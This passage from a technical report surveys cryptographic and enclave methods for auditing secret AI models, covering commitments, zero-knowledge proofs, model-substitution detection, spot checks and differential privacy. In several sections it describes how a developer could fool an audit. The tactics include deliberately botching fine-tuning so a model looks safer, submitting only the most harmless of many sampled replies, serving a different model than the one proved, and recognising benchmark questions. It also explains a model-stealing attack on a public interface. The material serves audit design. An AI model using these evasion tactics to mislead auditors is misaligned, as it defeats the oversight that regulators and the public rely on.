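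Whether an approximation counts as the same model depends on what the auditor wants to claim. For a score over several hundred questions, a good approximation is probably close enough, and the change in score may well be smaller than the 7.5 points that Schnabl and colleagues' compressed model lost on MMLU. For a claim about one reply, such as "the model gave a working recipe", the auditor should have the original model confirm it, which would mean showing the question to the developer or using an enclave.

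The two sides can estimate the accuracy loss with little computation, because the substitutes also run at normal speed on unencrypted data. The developer could run both versions of the model on public biology questions and count how many answers change. Any audit that uses such methods should require this comparison. The audit report should also identify the altered version separately. Fan and colleagues mathematically transform the weights to keep the internal values small, so the hash of the weights would no longer match the original's.

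Das and colleagues found that 40 of their 62 systems used approximation, another 14 changed the architecture, and only 7 ran the model exactly. In 17 papers, the advertised speed-up came mainly from a changed model or an easier task. A developer who picks the fastest system could easily choose the one that alters the model most.

### Arc and audits after the fact

In the settings described so far, the auditor chooses the questions and the model already exists. Lycklama and colleagues built Arc for cases where several organisations train or run a model privately and somebody requests an audit later. In their example, banks jointly train a model to assess credit risk, and a customer who received a bad rating might want to know which data led to it. By then, a bank could submit different data for the audit from those it used in training.

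Arc prevents this with commitments, which are short published values that keep the owner of hidden data from changing it unnoticed. After training, the parties sign a receipt containing commitments to the training data, the random choices made in training and the finished model. When a customer gets a prediction, Arc adds commitments to the customer's input and the answer. The customer's receipt is 720 bytes, regardless of the model's size. In a later audit, everyone enters their data again as secret shares, and Arc checks the shares against the receipt before running the audit. If something doesn't match, the protocol identifies who is at fault.

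The obvious way to check would be to compute a hash of the shared data, but hash functions are very slow under multi-party computation. Arc treats the data *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*d*</sub> as the coefficients of a polynomial:

*g*(*β*) = *x*<sub>1</sub>*β* + *x*<sub>2</sub>*β*<sup>2</sup> + … + *x*<sub>*d*</sub>*β*<sup>*d*</sup>

The owner commits to *g* at the start. During the audit, the parties draw a random number *β*, compute *g*(*β*) from the shares and ask the owner to prove that the committed polynomial has the same value there. Since everyone knows *β*, this computation takes only additions and multiplications by public numbers, which need no messages. Suppose a bank committed to the data (7, 5) and later enters (7, 6). With *β* = 10 and modulo 101, the first pair gives 65 and the second 64, so the check detects the change. Two different polynomials can agree at a few points,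 but Arc works with numbers so large that picking one of those points at random is practically impossible. Arc also adds a random mask to the opened value, because the value alone would reveal something about the data.

The check takes little time compared with training. Lycklama and colleagues' largest model was an 85-million-parameter version of BERT, an older language model. One round of private training took 5.4 days, and Arc added 11 minutes. Hashing would have added 1.1 days, and a third method 16 weeks. For a single prediction, the check took at least ten times as long as the prediction itself, but still only seconds or minutes.

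Arc can then test whether small changes to the input would alter the prediction, whether the model treats similar people alike, and which training examples and input features mattered most. Knowing those examples and features could help an institute find where a model had learned something dangerous. But BERT is about a hundred times smaller than the 8-billion-parameter models above. The team did not try to train or audit it over a long-distance network with parties who might cheat, because that was at or beyond the limits of the technology.

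Later work handles larger models by giving up some certainty. According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, Priveri runs Llama 2 among several parties and inserts test inputs at random positions to catch anyone who departs from the agreed model. The tests make cheating risky but don't prove that every answer is right. Priveri also checks only the running of the model, whereas Arc links an answer back to the training data.

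Most other systems would not detect cheating. Of the 62 that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume honest-but-curious parties and only 4 protect against parties who break the rules. In the biology audit, homomorphic encryption would keep the developer from reading the questions, but the developer could run a safer model on them without the institute knowing. Preventing this also requires a proof of correct computation.

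### Who could hold the shares?

Many of the faster multi-party systems rely on the non-collusion assumption, that certain parties will not pool what they know. In the worked example, a dealer who handed out the triple knows that *a* is 20 and *b* is 30. If the dealer tells the institute the value of *a*, the institute can add 20 to the opened value of −13 to get the weight, 7. If the dealer tells the developer the value of *b*, the developer can work out the input.

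Arc also needs an assumption of this kind, although Scaramuzza and colleagues write that it doesn't. Lycklama and colleagues require at least one honest party among those doing each shared computation, and they ran their tests with three-party protocols in which any two parties could combine their shares and recover everything.

Their paper defines the roles but doesn't suggest which organisations might fill them. In an AI audit, the developer and the institute would naturally be two of the three parties. Each then has to trust only that the third party will not collude with the other. The third could be another country's AI institute, a university, a public computing centre or a nonprofit such as AVERI. A body that depends on the developer for funding or computing power would be a poor choice, as would one that answers to the same government as the institute.

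The machines must be separate as well as the organisations. If all three parties rent servers from the same cloud company, that company could collect all the shares, and so could an attacker who broke into it. Running the same software is also risky, because one flaw could expose every party.

Collusion is hard to detect because two parties can privately combine their shares without the protocol recording it, even years later if they have kept copies. A contract can forbid this and require both parties to delete their shares, but the developer would again be relying on a promise, this time about its weights. A developer may reasonably prefer homomorphic encryption, which is slower but keeps the weights on the developer's own systems and needs no third party.

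## Zero-knowledge proofs about hidden models and training data

A zero-knowledge proof can show that the developer ran the right model, which homomorphic encryption alone does not. The developer convinces the institute that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In the biology audit, the statement might be that the model the developer committed to gives a particular answer to a particular question.

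Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, define three properties that such a proof needs:

- **Completeness.** If the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the auditor accepts the proof.
- **Soundness.** If the statement is false, a cheating developer has only a negligible chance of getting the auditor to accept it.
- **Zero knowledge.** The proof reveals nothing about the weights or the model's internal values except that the statement is true.

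Designers usually also want the proof to be succinct, meaning that checking it is much faster than running the original computation. Anyone can then check it without a large computer, even years later.

A zero-knowledge proof protects only the secrets of the party that makes it. The developer has to read the institute's questions to prove the answers, so the questions need some other protection. One option would be to run the proof software inside an enclave. If someone broke that enclave, the questions would leak, but the developer still couldn't fake the score.

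### From a model to a proof

The developer first commits to its weights, as the parties do in Arc, and can reuse the commitment in later audits. Making the commitment took Liang and colleagues 138 to 206 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

The next step is to write the model's computation as equations over a finite field, which here means whole numbers modulo a large prime. Additions and multiplications carry over directly, but other operations need extra equations. Suppose the model has to divide *a* = 18 by *c* = 5 and round to the nearest whole number. The developer supplies the answer *b* = 4 and a remainder *r* = 1, and the proof shows that

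2*a* + *c* = 2*cb* + *r*, with 0 ≤ *r* < 2*c*

Both sides of the equation equal 41. If the developer claimed that the answer was 3, the remainder would have to be 11, which is outside the permitted range. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses this equation for rounding. For a function such as the exponential in softmax, the developer can prove that each input-output pair appears in a public table, so the proof does not need the polynomial approximations common in homomorphic encryption.

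Working modulo a prime creates a loophole. Modulo 101, 20 × 6 is 19, so a developer could pass off 19 as the true product. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) closes the loophole by also proving that the numbers are small enough to keep both sides of every equation below the prime.

The developer then proves that all the equations hold for the committed weights, and the institute checks the proof.

### Catching a false matrix product

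Matrix multiplications make up most of a model's arithmetic. Suppose the developer claims that *AB* = *C*, where *A* contains activations and *B* contains weights. If each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, recomputing the product the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. A verifier who can see the matrices can instead pick a random vector *r* and check whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

This only involves multiplying a matrix by a vector three times, or about 50 million multiplications.

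For example, working modulo 101, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the developer claims a product *C* whose last number is 51. The verifier picks *r* = (10, 3) and computes *Br* = (68, 94), then *A*(*Br*) = (54, 75). Since *Cr* is (54, 78), the verifier knows that *C* is wrong.

A false product passes only if *r* happens to cancel the error, which has at most a 1 in 101 chance here. Real systems draw their random numbers from much larger sets; those in Sable contain about 2<sup>124</sup> elements or more. But the developer must fix *C* before it learns *r*. If it knew that *r* would be (10, 3), it could change the second row of *C* to (46, 40), and the check would still give 75.

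The institute isn't allowed to see *A* or *B*, so it can't do this check itself. The developer commits to the matrices, then learns the random challenge and proves that the committed matrices pass. It also has to prove where the matrices came from, or it could prove a correct product of the wrong ones. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) therefore requires proof that *A* is the output of the previous step and that *B* matches the committed weights. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, these links run backwards through the model, from the answer to the question, which the institute already knows.

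Polynomial commitments like Arc's let the developer reveal a single number that depends on a whole matrix and prove that the number is correct. These numbers leak a little about the weights, so a zero-knowledge system hides them with random masks. Sable has no masks, and Solberg estimates that unmasked proofs would reveal a secret model's weights after about 20,000 uses.

The developer can compute the challenge itself by hashing its commitments, so the institute doesn't have to send one. Any change to the matrices also changes the challenge.

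### ZkAudit: from training data to audit

In ZkAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the developer first proves how a model was trained. The developer commits to every training example and shuffles the examples using a public source of random numbers, because a dishonest trainer could plant hidden behaviour just by choosing their order. Training starts from random weights or a public model. For each step, the developer proves that it calculated the new weights correctly from the committed data, and at the end it publishes a commitment to the final weights.

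An outsider can then propose any calculation on the data, the weights or both. The developer runs it and publishes the result, with a proof that the calculation used the same data and weights as in training.

The team tested ZkAudit on a small film recommender and on MobileNet v2, an image classifier with at most a few million parameters. For the largest version of MobileNet, proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. The proof was 9 kilobytes and took 10 milliseconds to check.

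On photographs of skin diseases, flowers and cars, the classifiers were 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points less accurate than classifiers trained the ordinary way. Keeping the loss this small required rounding to the nearest number. In a separate test on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, always rounding down lowered accuracy by about 10 to 11 points.

The cheapest proof of training that stayed within 1% of ordinary accuracy would have cost $282. This is an estimate, because the team ran the training in full but calculated the cost of proving it. The audits cost extra:

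| Audit | What the developer proves | Data | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright | Features of every training image differ from those of the rightsholder's image | 1,020 flower photographs | $108 |
| Demographic disparity | Summary statistics about the groups in the data | Same | $108 |
| Censorship | How highly the system ranks an item compared with a random sample | 600 or 14,979 samples | $0.42 or $10.59 |
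| Counterfactual | How recommendations change if the developer retrains with other inputs or settings | 900,188 film ratings | $8,456 |

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the last figure with the $13 million cost of an average financial audit of a large American company. The comparison makes ZkAudit look too cheap, because the recommender is tiny. The copyright search cost about ten cents per image, and at that rate, searching a billion documents for papers on pathogens would cost about $100 million. The team expected a newer technique to cut costs at least tenfold but had not implemented it.

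The copyright result is also only as reliable as the measure of similarity, since a close paraphrase of a forbidden paper might count as a different document. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against someone tampering with the training data before the developer commits to it.

Proofs of language-model training have so far covered only a small part of the process. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For the 13-billion-parameter model OPT-13B, the commitments took 554 seconds and proving took another 249. Proving the original training of such a model would be a far larger task.

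### Proving a benchmark score

An auditor may care more about what a model can do than how it was trained. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses a toolkit called ezkl to prove benchmark results for models with secret weights. The developer runs the model on each test item, makes a proof for each answer and publishes the proofs together. Every proof contains the hash of the weights, so readers can see that the same model gave all the answers.

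If the developer publishes every answer, a competitor could train an imitation of the model on them. The developer can avoid this with a further proof that checks the proofs of the individual answers and reveals only the final score. But auditors can use the full set of answers to look for problems that nobody had planned to test. For example, they might find that a face-recognition system with a good overall score does much worse for some groups of people.

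In 2024, the method worked only for very small models. Proving a single token from a nanoGPT language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds and required a 219-gigabyte proving key. At that rate, a test of 300 multiple-choice questions would have taken almost ten days, with one token per answer. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports a proving time of 14 seconds on a laptop for a nanoGPT model of the same size, compared with 237 seconds in ezkl's own later benchmark.

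A developer that knows the test before it commits to a model can train the model to pass. Liang and colleagues prevent this by fixing the order of events. The auditor chooses the measure and the range of acceptable results, then the developer commits to the weights, and then the auditor reveals the test items. This protects only one audit, because the developer has seen the items by the end and the auditor would need new ones for the next model.

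### Proofs for language models in 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. Solberg, who built the rival system Sable, gives detailed figures for FlashProve. It proves inference for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. FlashProve hides the weights, and a computer has checked the proof of its underlying mathematics. The programs that implement it have only had ordinary testing, so a bug could still let a false proof pass.

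The table compares it with other systems. The figures for zkLLM, an influential system from 2024, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is an independent researcher's attempt to go further. A dash means the named source gives no comparable figure.

| System | Model | Text per proof | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights |
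| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ezkl, by South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 1 token | 46 minutes | 0.7 MB | 2.7 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | – | 6.5 minutes | 183 KB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues | Several, 1.1 to 13 billion | 512 tokens | 41 to 131 seconds | 17 to 20 MiB for the smaller models | Under 0.5 seconds | By design |
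| Sable, by Solberg | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 135 MiB | 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve, cited by Solberg | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | – | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next, by Song | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | – | 7.5 minutes | 8 MiB | – | By design |

Some of these figures are less reliable than others. Liang and colleagues added up the times of separate operations on artificial data instead of timing a complete proof. Song's paper does not complete the argument that its faster version hides everything it should. Independent tests are rare, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports a rerun of one published set-up on a model with 0.27 billion parameters. The rerun reached 57.1 tokens per minute, 89% of the originally reported rate.

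Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable, measured against a different baseline. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from June 2026, called industry systems of this kind "early-stage infrastructure". That still seems right for a company that serves millions of users, but the overhead is already acceptable for an audit. At FlashProve's speed, proving the answers to 300 multiple-choice questions would take about 46 minutes on one H100.

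Written replies are harder to verify. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but to a looser standard. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, and FlashProve doesn't check the random choice. A dishonest developer could therefore generate many replies to a question about pathogens and submit the most harmless one, or cut a reply short before the dangerous part. Sable prevents both by proving the whole reply, including where it ends, using random numbers the developer didn't choose.

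### The model in the proof is a rounded copy

Companies usually run models in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding can make results differ slightly between machines. A proof needs one exact answer, so most of these systems prove the computations of a copy of the model that uses only whole numbers.

Sable's copy of Qwen2.5 had 8.3% higher perplexity than the original and chose the same most likely token in only 86.3% of positions. Solberg traced about a third of the perplexity gap to storing some values in the attention calculation in 8 bits. FlashProve's copy disagreed with the 16-bit model in 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another.

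Despite these disagreements, Sable's copies of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. No comparable figures exist for FlashProve or for questions about pathogens.

The cleanest solution would be for the developer to serve the whole-number version to everyone. The proof would then cover the exact model people use, though they might get slightly worse answers. FlashProve-Next tries to prove the floating-point computations as companies run them, by checking that each operation's rounding stays within a set tolerance. So far, its complete proof covers only a small model.

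### Compared with enclaves, sampling and multi-party computation

Scaramuzza and colleagues set full proofs beside three alternatives, using their own measurements and figures from older papers.

| Method | What the auditor relies on | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A proof of every result | Cryptography | 594 milliseconds for a tiny credit-style model that normally takes 4.7 microseconds |
| A proof of 1 result in 1,000 | Cryptography and random sampling | 1.49 milliseconds per result on average, same model |
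| Enclave | The chip and its manufacturer | 1.05 to 2.13 times the normal running time, for image classifiers |
| Multi-party computation | Parties that don't collude | 30 seconds and gigabytes of messages, for an image classifier |

They conclude that full proofs suit on-demand audits, in which an auditor wants evidence about a single result and may check it months later. Enclaves suit auditors who trust the hardware, and sampling suits a constant stream of requests.

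The conclusion is sensible, but the numbers behind it are weak. The sampling test used three runs of 300 inputs, so proving 1 in 1,000 should have produced about one proof in total. For another small model, sampling appeared faster than running the model with no protection, probably because no input was selected for proof. The enclave figures come from old processors, and newer GPUs lose only a few percent of performance. Most importantly, the models are tiny. For large language models, the gap between proofs and enclaves is now roughly 70-fold, not 100,000-fold.

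### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof about a training set covers only the data the developer committed to. With a full proof of training, the developer can't train on pathogen papers and leave them out of the commitment, because the weights would no longer follow from the committed data. But it could train on text that another model generated from those papers. Without a proof of training, which nobody has produced for a leading model, the developer could commit to a clean dataset that it never used.

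The same problem affects the inputs to an audit. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that an audit of a social network's recommendations would also have to show that the posts and user records were genuine and that the company had prepared them correctly.

South and colleagues write that a proved result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A developer could try 50 benchmarks and publish valid proofs for only the five that make its model look safest. Having an outside body choose the test prevents this, but that body can still choose a poor test, such as one that asks about pathogens only in English.

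Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a "deployment integrity gap," in which a company can prove results for the model it committed to while serving a different one. Attestation could close the gap if the company runs its service in enclaves. Otherwise, someone has to check the service itself.

### Model substitution

A company has an incentive to swap its model for a smaller one, which costs less to run. Qu, Sun and colleagues developed the proof system in *zkGPT* with this kind of cheating in mind. After an audit, the company might also swap models to sell a more capable version than the one that passed.

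Detecting a model swap from replies alone is difficult. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses how a provider can evade detection by serving a compressed copy of the right model, using a substitute for only some requests, or recognising benchmark questions and treating them differently. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a cheap statistical test for checking companies that resell access to other firms' models. The test, tried on 16 models from 10 families, compares the reseller's replies with a fingerprint taken from a reference service. This works for resellers, but an institute that suspects the developer itself may have no trustworthy reference.

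Proving every reply would show whether the developer always used the audited model, but it would be expensive. South and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach, "predict, then prove", in which the developer answers at once and generates the proof later. Users or auditors can also request proofs for only a random sample of replies. If a developer used the wrong model for 5% of requests, checking 60 random replies would catch it about 95% of the time. The sampled replies should come from ordinary accounts, because otherwise the developer could serve the audited model only to the institute.

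This works well only if the developer serves users the same version of the model that it can generate proofs for. If users get the floating-point model instead, an honest developer may fail to reproduce some replies, and a dishonest one can blame rounding for the mismatches.

### Spot checks without a full proof

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the prover commits to every intermediate value in a run and then reveals a few, which the verifier checks against one another. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with zkLLM. The verifier needed about 12 milliseconds. But each check may miss an error elsewhere in the model. It also reveals some of the weights, so the developer of a secret model would have to limit the number of checks.

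Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, keep the weights hidden by doing the checks in an enclave. Their system, AFTUNE, divides a fine-tuning run into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few training steps. The developer trains on ordinary GPUs and sends the client hashes of the values at the edges of each block. Later, the client picks some blocks at random, and an enclave recalculates them from the stored values. AFTUNE checks inference the same way, but divides it into blocks by layer only.

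In the biology audit, a developer could make its model look safer than it is by deliberately botching the fine-tuning meant to restore suppressed knowledge. AFTUNE would let the institute check whether the fine-tuning was done properly.

The chance of catching a cheat depends on how much of the run it touches. If the client checks a fraction *π* of the blocks and the developer has falsified *k* of them, then

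chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − *π*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If 100 of 1,000 blocks are false, checking 1% of the blocks catches the developer about 65% of the time. If only one block is false, the chance falls to 1%. The client can therefore easily catch a developer who skips most of the training, but would have to check nearly every block to reliably catch a small change to one.

Recording the hashes slowed training by 18% to 36% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and by 11% to 28% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The Llama run produced 131 to 201 gigabytes of stored values for every 2,048 training examples. Checking one block in the enclave took 21 to 76 seconds.

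Rounding is a problem here too, because the enclave's results never exactly match the GPU's. Jin and colleagues allow small differences, but for inference in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the differences were large enough for an attacker to hide tampering. With 32-bit numbers, the differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. A developer that normally serves its model in 16 bits would have to run it more slowly in 32 bits or accept a weak check.

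Jin and colleagues chose this design partly because they thought full proofs required too much computation and enclaves were too small to hold a whole large model. For inference, FlashProve and Pour Demain's trial have since weakened both reasons. The reasons remain stronger for fine-tuning, where proofs are still limited and memory needs are higher.

### Fixed claims and exploratory tests

All of these proofs require the auditor and the developer to agree on a calculation before the developer can prove its result. They suit a claim such as "this model scored below 20% on the agreed questions", but not an auditor who is still working out what to ask.

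In an exploratory test, the institute might notice an odd reply, try a different wording, look at the activations of one layer and then fine-tune the model to see what changes. Trying a different wording is easy because the proof uses the same equations for any input, but somebody has to write and check new equations for each new kind of analysis.

The zero-knowledge property itself also hinders exploratory auditing, because the auditor learns only the agreed result and can't notice things that nobody agreed to look for.

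The institute can first explore the model at normal speed, through an enclave or an ordinary interface. It can then ask for proofs of the replies its conclusions depend on, if the developer committed to the weights before the test began.

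## Limiting what audit results reveal

Enclaves, encryption and proofs can hide a computation, but the auditor still has to receive an answer, which can reveal the developer's secrets. This problem of output privacy arises even when the auditor sees only what an ordinary customer sees.

### How an ordinary interface exposed a model's last layer

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that a paying customer could extract part of a commercial model through its public interface. A language model's last layer turns a list of internal numbers into a much longer list of scores, one for each token in its vocabulary. In the 65-billion-parameter Llama, 8,192 internal numbers become 32,000 scores, so the scores cannot all vary independently.

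If a toy model has two internal numbers, *a* and *b*, and three tokens whose scores are *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, three prompts might give the scores (1, 2, 3), (4, 1, 5) and (2, 2, 4). The third score is always the sum of the other two, so anyone who compares them can conclude that the model computes all three from only two numbers. With a real model, an attacker collects the scores for thousands of prompts and uses standard linear algebra to count how many of these sets of scores are independent. This count is the model's hidden dimension, or width, which is a clue to its total size. The same calculation recovers the weights of the last layer, up to an unknown mixing of the internal numbers.

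OpenAI's interface showed the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but customers could raise the score of any token to move it into the top five. Extracting the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, cost less than $20. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers recovered only the layer's width. OpenAI confirmed the figures and asked them not to publish them. The researchers estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000.

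The team warned OpenAI and Google before publishing, and both companies changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues discuss defences that include removing the setting that adjusts scores, forbidding customers to combine it with log-probabilities, and adding noise to the scores. Each makes the interface less useful to legitimate users, especially auditors, because log-probabilities are one of the main things that grey-box access adds.

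The last layer is a small part of a model, about 0.4% of the weights in the Llama example, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go beyond it. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a method that can detect a narrow layer just below the last one. This reveals something about the architecture but falls far short of copying the model.

### Bulk theft and small secrets

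A cap on how much data can leave the test environment is a simple defence against theft of the whole model. At one megabyte a day, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 2,700 years. The cap would hardly affect an audit that needs only text, since 300 replies of 300 tokens each come to roughly 0.4 megabytes. Tlaie and Farrell add that limiting bandwidth makes attempted large-scale theft easier to notice.

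The cap does not protect small secrets. A model's width is a four- or five-digit number, so it fits in a single reply. It could even fit in the scores. A score rounded to a whole percentage can take 101 values, so two scores can encode any number up to about 10,000. Test code written to leak the width could report it this way, so someone has to catch such code before it runs.

Activations fall between these extremes. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, one layer produces 4,096 numbers per token, or about 8 kilobytes. If the biology institute wanted that layer's activations for 300 questions of 100 tokens each, it would have to export about 246 megabytes, which would take eight months at one megabyte a day. All 32 layers would take more than 21 years. If the institute instead runs its probe next to the model, it can export only the probe's result for each question, or 300 numbers in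 total.

### What the controls do to activations and gradients

Even a small release of raw internal values, such as gradients or activations, can reveal a model's weights. If a layer computes 3*x*<sub>1</sub> + 5*x*<sub>2</sub>, its gradient with respect to the two inputs is (3, 5), which are the layer's weights. Activations reveal weights more slowly, because someone who sees the inputs and outputs of a matrix multiplication can solve for the matrix after enough different inputs. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker with access to gradients copied a small two-layer network almost exactly. They note that such attacks do not scale to commercial language models, partly because outsiders can only feed in tokens. An auditor with white-box access would not face that obstacle.

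Developers have five main controls, and most arrangements would combine several.

| Control | What it helps to prevent | Effect on activation and gradient access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved queries | Code written to extract weights or user data | The auditor can run probes and gradient searches, but each new idea needs approval |
| Aggregated results | Reading individual records or internal values | Averages and total scores get through; the auditor cannot examine one odd case |
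| Export limits | Copying the weights in bulk | Raw activations mostly stay inside; conclusions drawn from them get out |
| Human review | Suspicious code or results that automatic rules miss | A reviewer can read code and text, but can't tell by looking what a file of activations gives away |
| Noise | Exact reconstruction from the results | Small differences between activations may disappear, and repeated queries can average the noise away |

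The biology audit should probably keep activations and gradients inside the enclave, run approved code on them there, and release only the results. These would be scores from a probe, for example, or the inputs found by a gradient search for ones that defeat the safeguards, which the institute could then try on the model.

Human review is hard to arrange because a developer that reads the replies before releasing them can often guess the auditor's questions, which would undo the secrecy that the enclave provided. The developer and the auditor could instead give the job to a neutral reviewer or to a program inside the enclave that both have approved.

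### Differential privacy

The controls described so far mainly protect the developer. Even an accurate total drawn from user records can expose an individual user. Suppose the institute also asks how many users of the public chatbot requested help with a dangerous pathogen, and the developer reports 3. A week later, one user closes her account, her record is deleted, and the developer reports 2. Anyone who sees both totals and knows that she left and nothing else changed can infer that she requested that help.

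Differential privacy limits this kind of inference by adding random noise to results. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let *M* be the procedure that produces the published result. The procedure satisfies *ε*-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>*ε*</sup> × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

The number *ε* (epsilon) is the privacy-loss budget. At *ε* = 1, changing one person's record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. At *ε* = 0.1 the factor is 1.1, and at *ε* = 5 it is 148, which is a weak guarantee. These limits hold regardless of what an attacker already knows.

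The Laplace mechanism is the standard way to meet the definition for a single number. It starts from the sensitivity Δ, the most that one record can change the true answer, and adds a random amount *z* drawn from the distribution

p(*z*) = (*ε* / 2Δ) e<sup>−*ε*|*z*|/Δ</sup>

The distribution peaks at zero and falls off symmetrically, with a standard deviation of √2 × Δ/*ε*. For the count of users, Δ is 1. If the true count changes from 3 to 2, the curve shifts by one, and at *ε* = 1 its height at any point changes by at most a factor of e, or about 2.7, so a published figure of 2.4 could easily have come from either count.

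### Three audit questions at epsilon 1

The amount of noise depends on the question, as three examples with *ε* = 1 show. The first two assume that the number of records is public, so one record can change a rate over *n* records by at most 1/*n*.

| Question | Most that one record can change | Noise (one standard deviation) | Range that contains the noise 95% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
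| Failure rate over 1,000 user records | 0.1 percentage points | 0.14 points | ±0.3 points |
| Failure rate over 20 user records | 5 points | 7 points | ±15 points |
| Number of rare incidents, true count 3 | 1 incident | 1.4 incidents | ±3 incidents |

The noise in the failure rate over 1,000 records hardly matters. If the model fails 5% of the time and the institute draws 1,000 records at random, sampling error moves the measured rate by about 0.7 points, five times as much as the noise. With 20 records, sampling error moves the rate by about 5 points and the noise by another 7, so the result is close to useless. Noise matters less as the sample grows because it is inversely proportional to the number of records, while sampling error shrinks only with the square root of that number.

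Rare incidents are the main difficulty for a safety audit. If the published count were rounded to a whole number, it would be right only 39% of the time. An auditor could tell 3 incidents from 30 but could not reliably tell 3 from 2, or 1 from none. If an incident means that a user obtained a working recipe for a pathogen, the purpose of the audit may be to find out whether even one occurred. Someone permitted to read those few conversations would have to examine them directly, under confidentiality rules.

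When noise is added to audit results, auditors can still measure rates over thousands of records, compare large groups and track trends over time. They cannot answer most questions about small groups, and can answer almost none about single cases.

These figures also hold only if each person contributes one record. If the 1,000 records are conversations from 25 users with 40 each, one user can change the failure rate by 4 points. Protecting that user's whole history at *ε* = 1 requires noise of 5.7 points instead of 0.14. A claim of differential privacy is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states whether it protects a person or a single conversation.

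### Spending the budget

Each further answer about the same records reveals a little more. In the simplest accounting, the *ε* values of the answers are added, so two answers at *ε* = 1 total 2. If the developer allows a total of 1 and the institute has ten questions about its 1,000 records, it can use 0.1 for each, and the noise in each failure rate rises from 0.14 to 1.4 percentage points.

Without a privacy budget, an auditor could ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, which would cut the noise to a tenth. The software therefore has to track how much of the budget has been used and refuse further questions once it is gone. This favours auditors who plan their questions in advance over those who follow up on surprising results.

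### Why noise does not protect the weights

Differential privacy hides the influence of one record among many, but a model's weights influence every reply. To extend the guarantee to the whole model, the developer would have to add enough noise to make any audit result almost as likely from one model as from another. A dangerous model would then get nearly the same range of scores as a safe one, so auditors could not reliably tell them apart.

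Tlaie and Farrell recommend differential privacy because audit results might otherwise expose training examples or the model's structure. Its mathematical guarantee can cover the training examples but not the structure. Adding noise to a model's output scores, which Carlini and colleagues tried in preliminary experiments, can still hinder the attack on the last layer, but without the same guarantee.

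A model may repeat personal details from its training data, and adding noise to a total does not protect those details if the auditor publishes the model's replies word for word. The institute's scores on its own biology questions need no noise to protect users, because the questions contain nobody's records.

### PySyft at LinkedIn and Dailymotion

The best-documented trial of these controls with outside researchers concerned recommendation algorithms. After a terrorist livestreamed an attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, governments and technology companies made the Christchurch Call, a pledge to act against extremist content online. A pilot under the Call, which ended in November 2023, gave four researchers remote access to records of what LinkedIn and Dailymotion had recommended to their users.

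Both companies used OpenMined's PySyft, but without the enclave that Anthropic and the UK institute later used with it. The researchers wrote their code on mock data and submitted it with an explanation of the question it was meant to answer. If the company approved the code, it ran on the company's server, and only the result left the server. According to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*, this arrangement also freed the researchers from legal liability.

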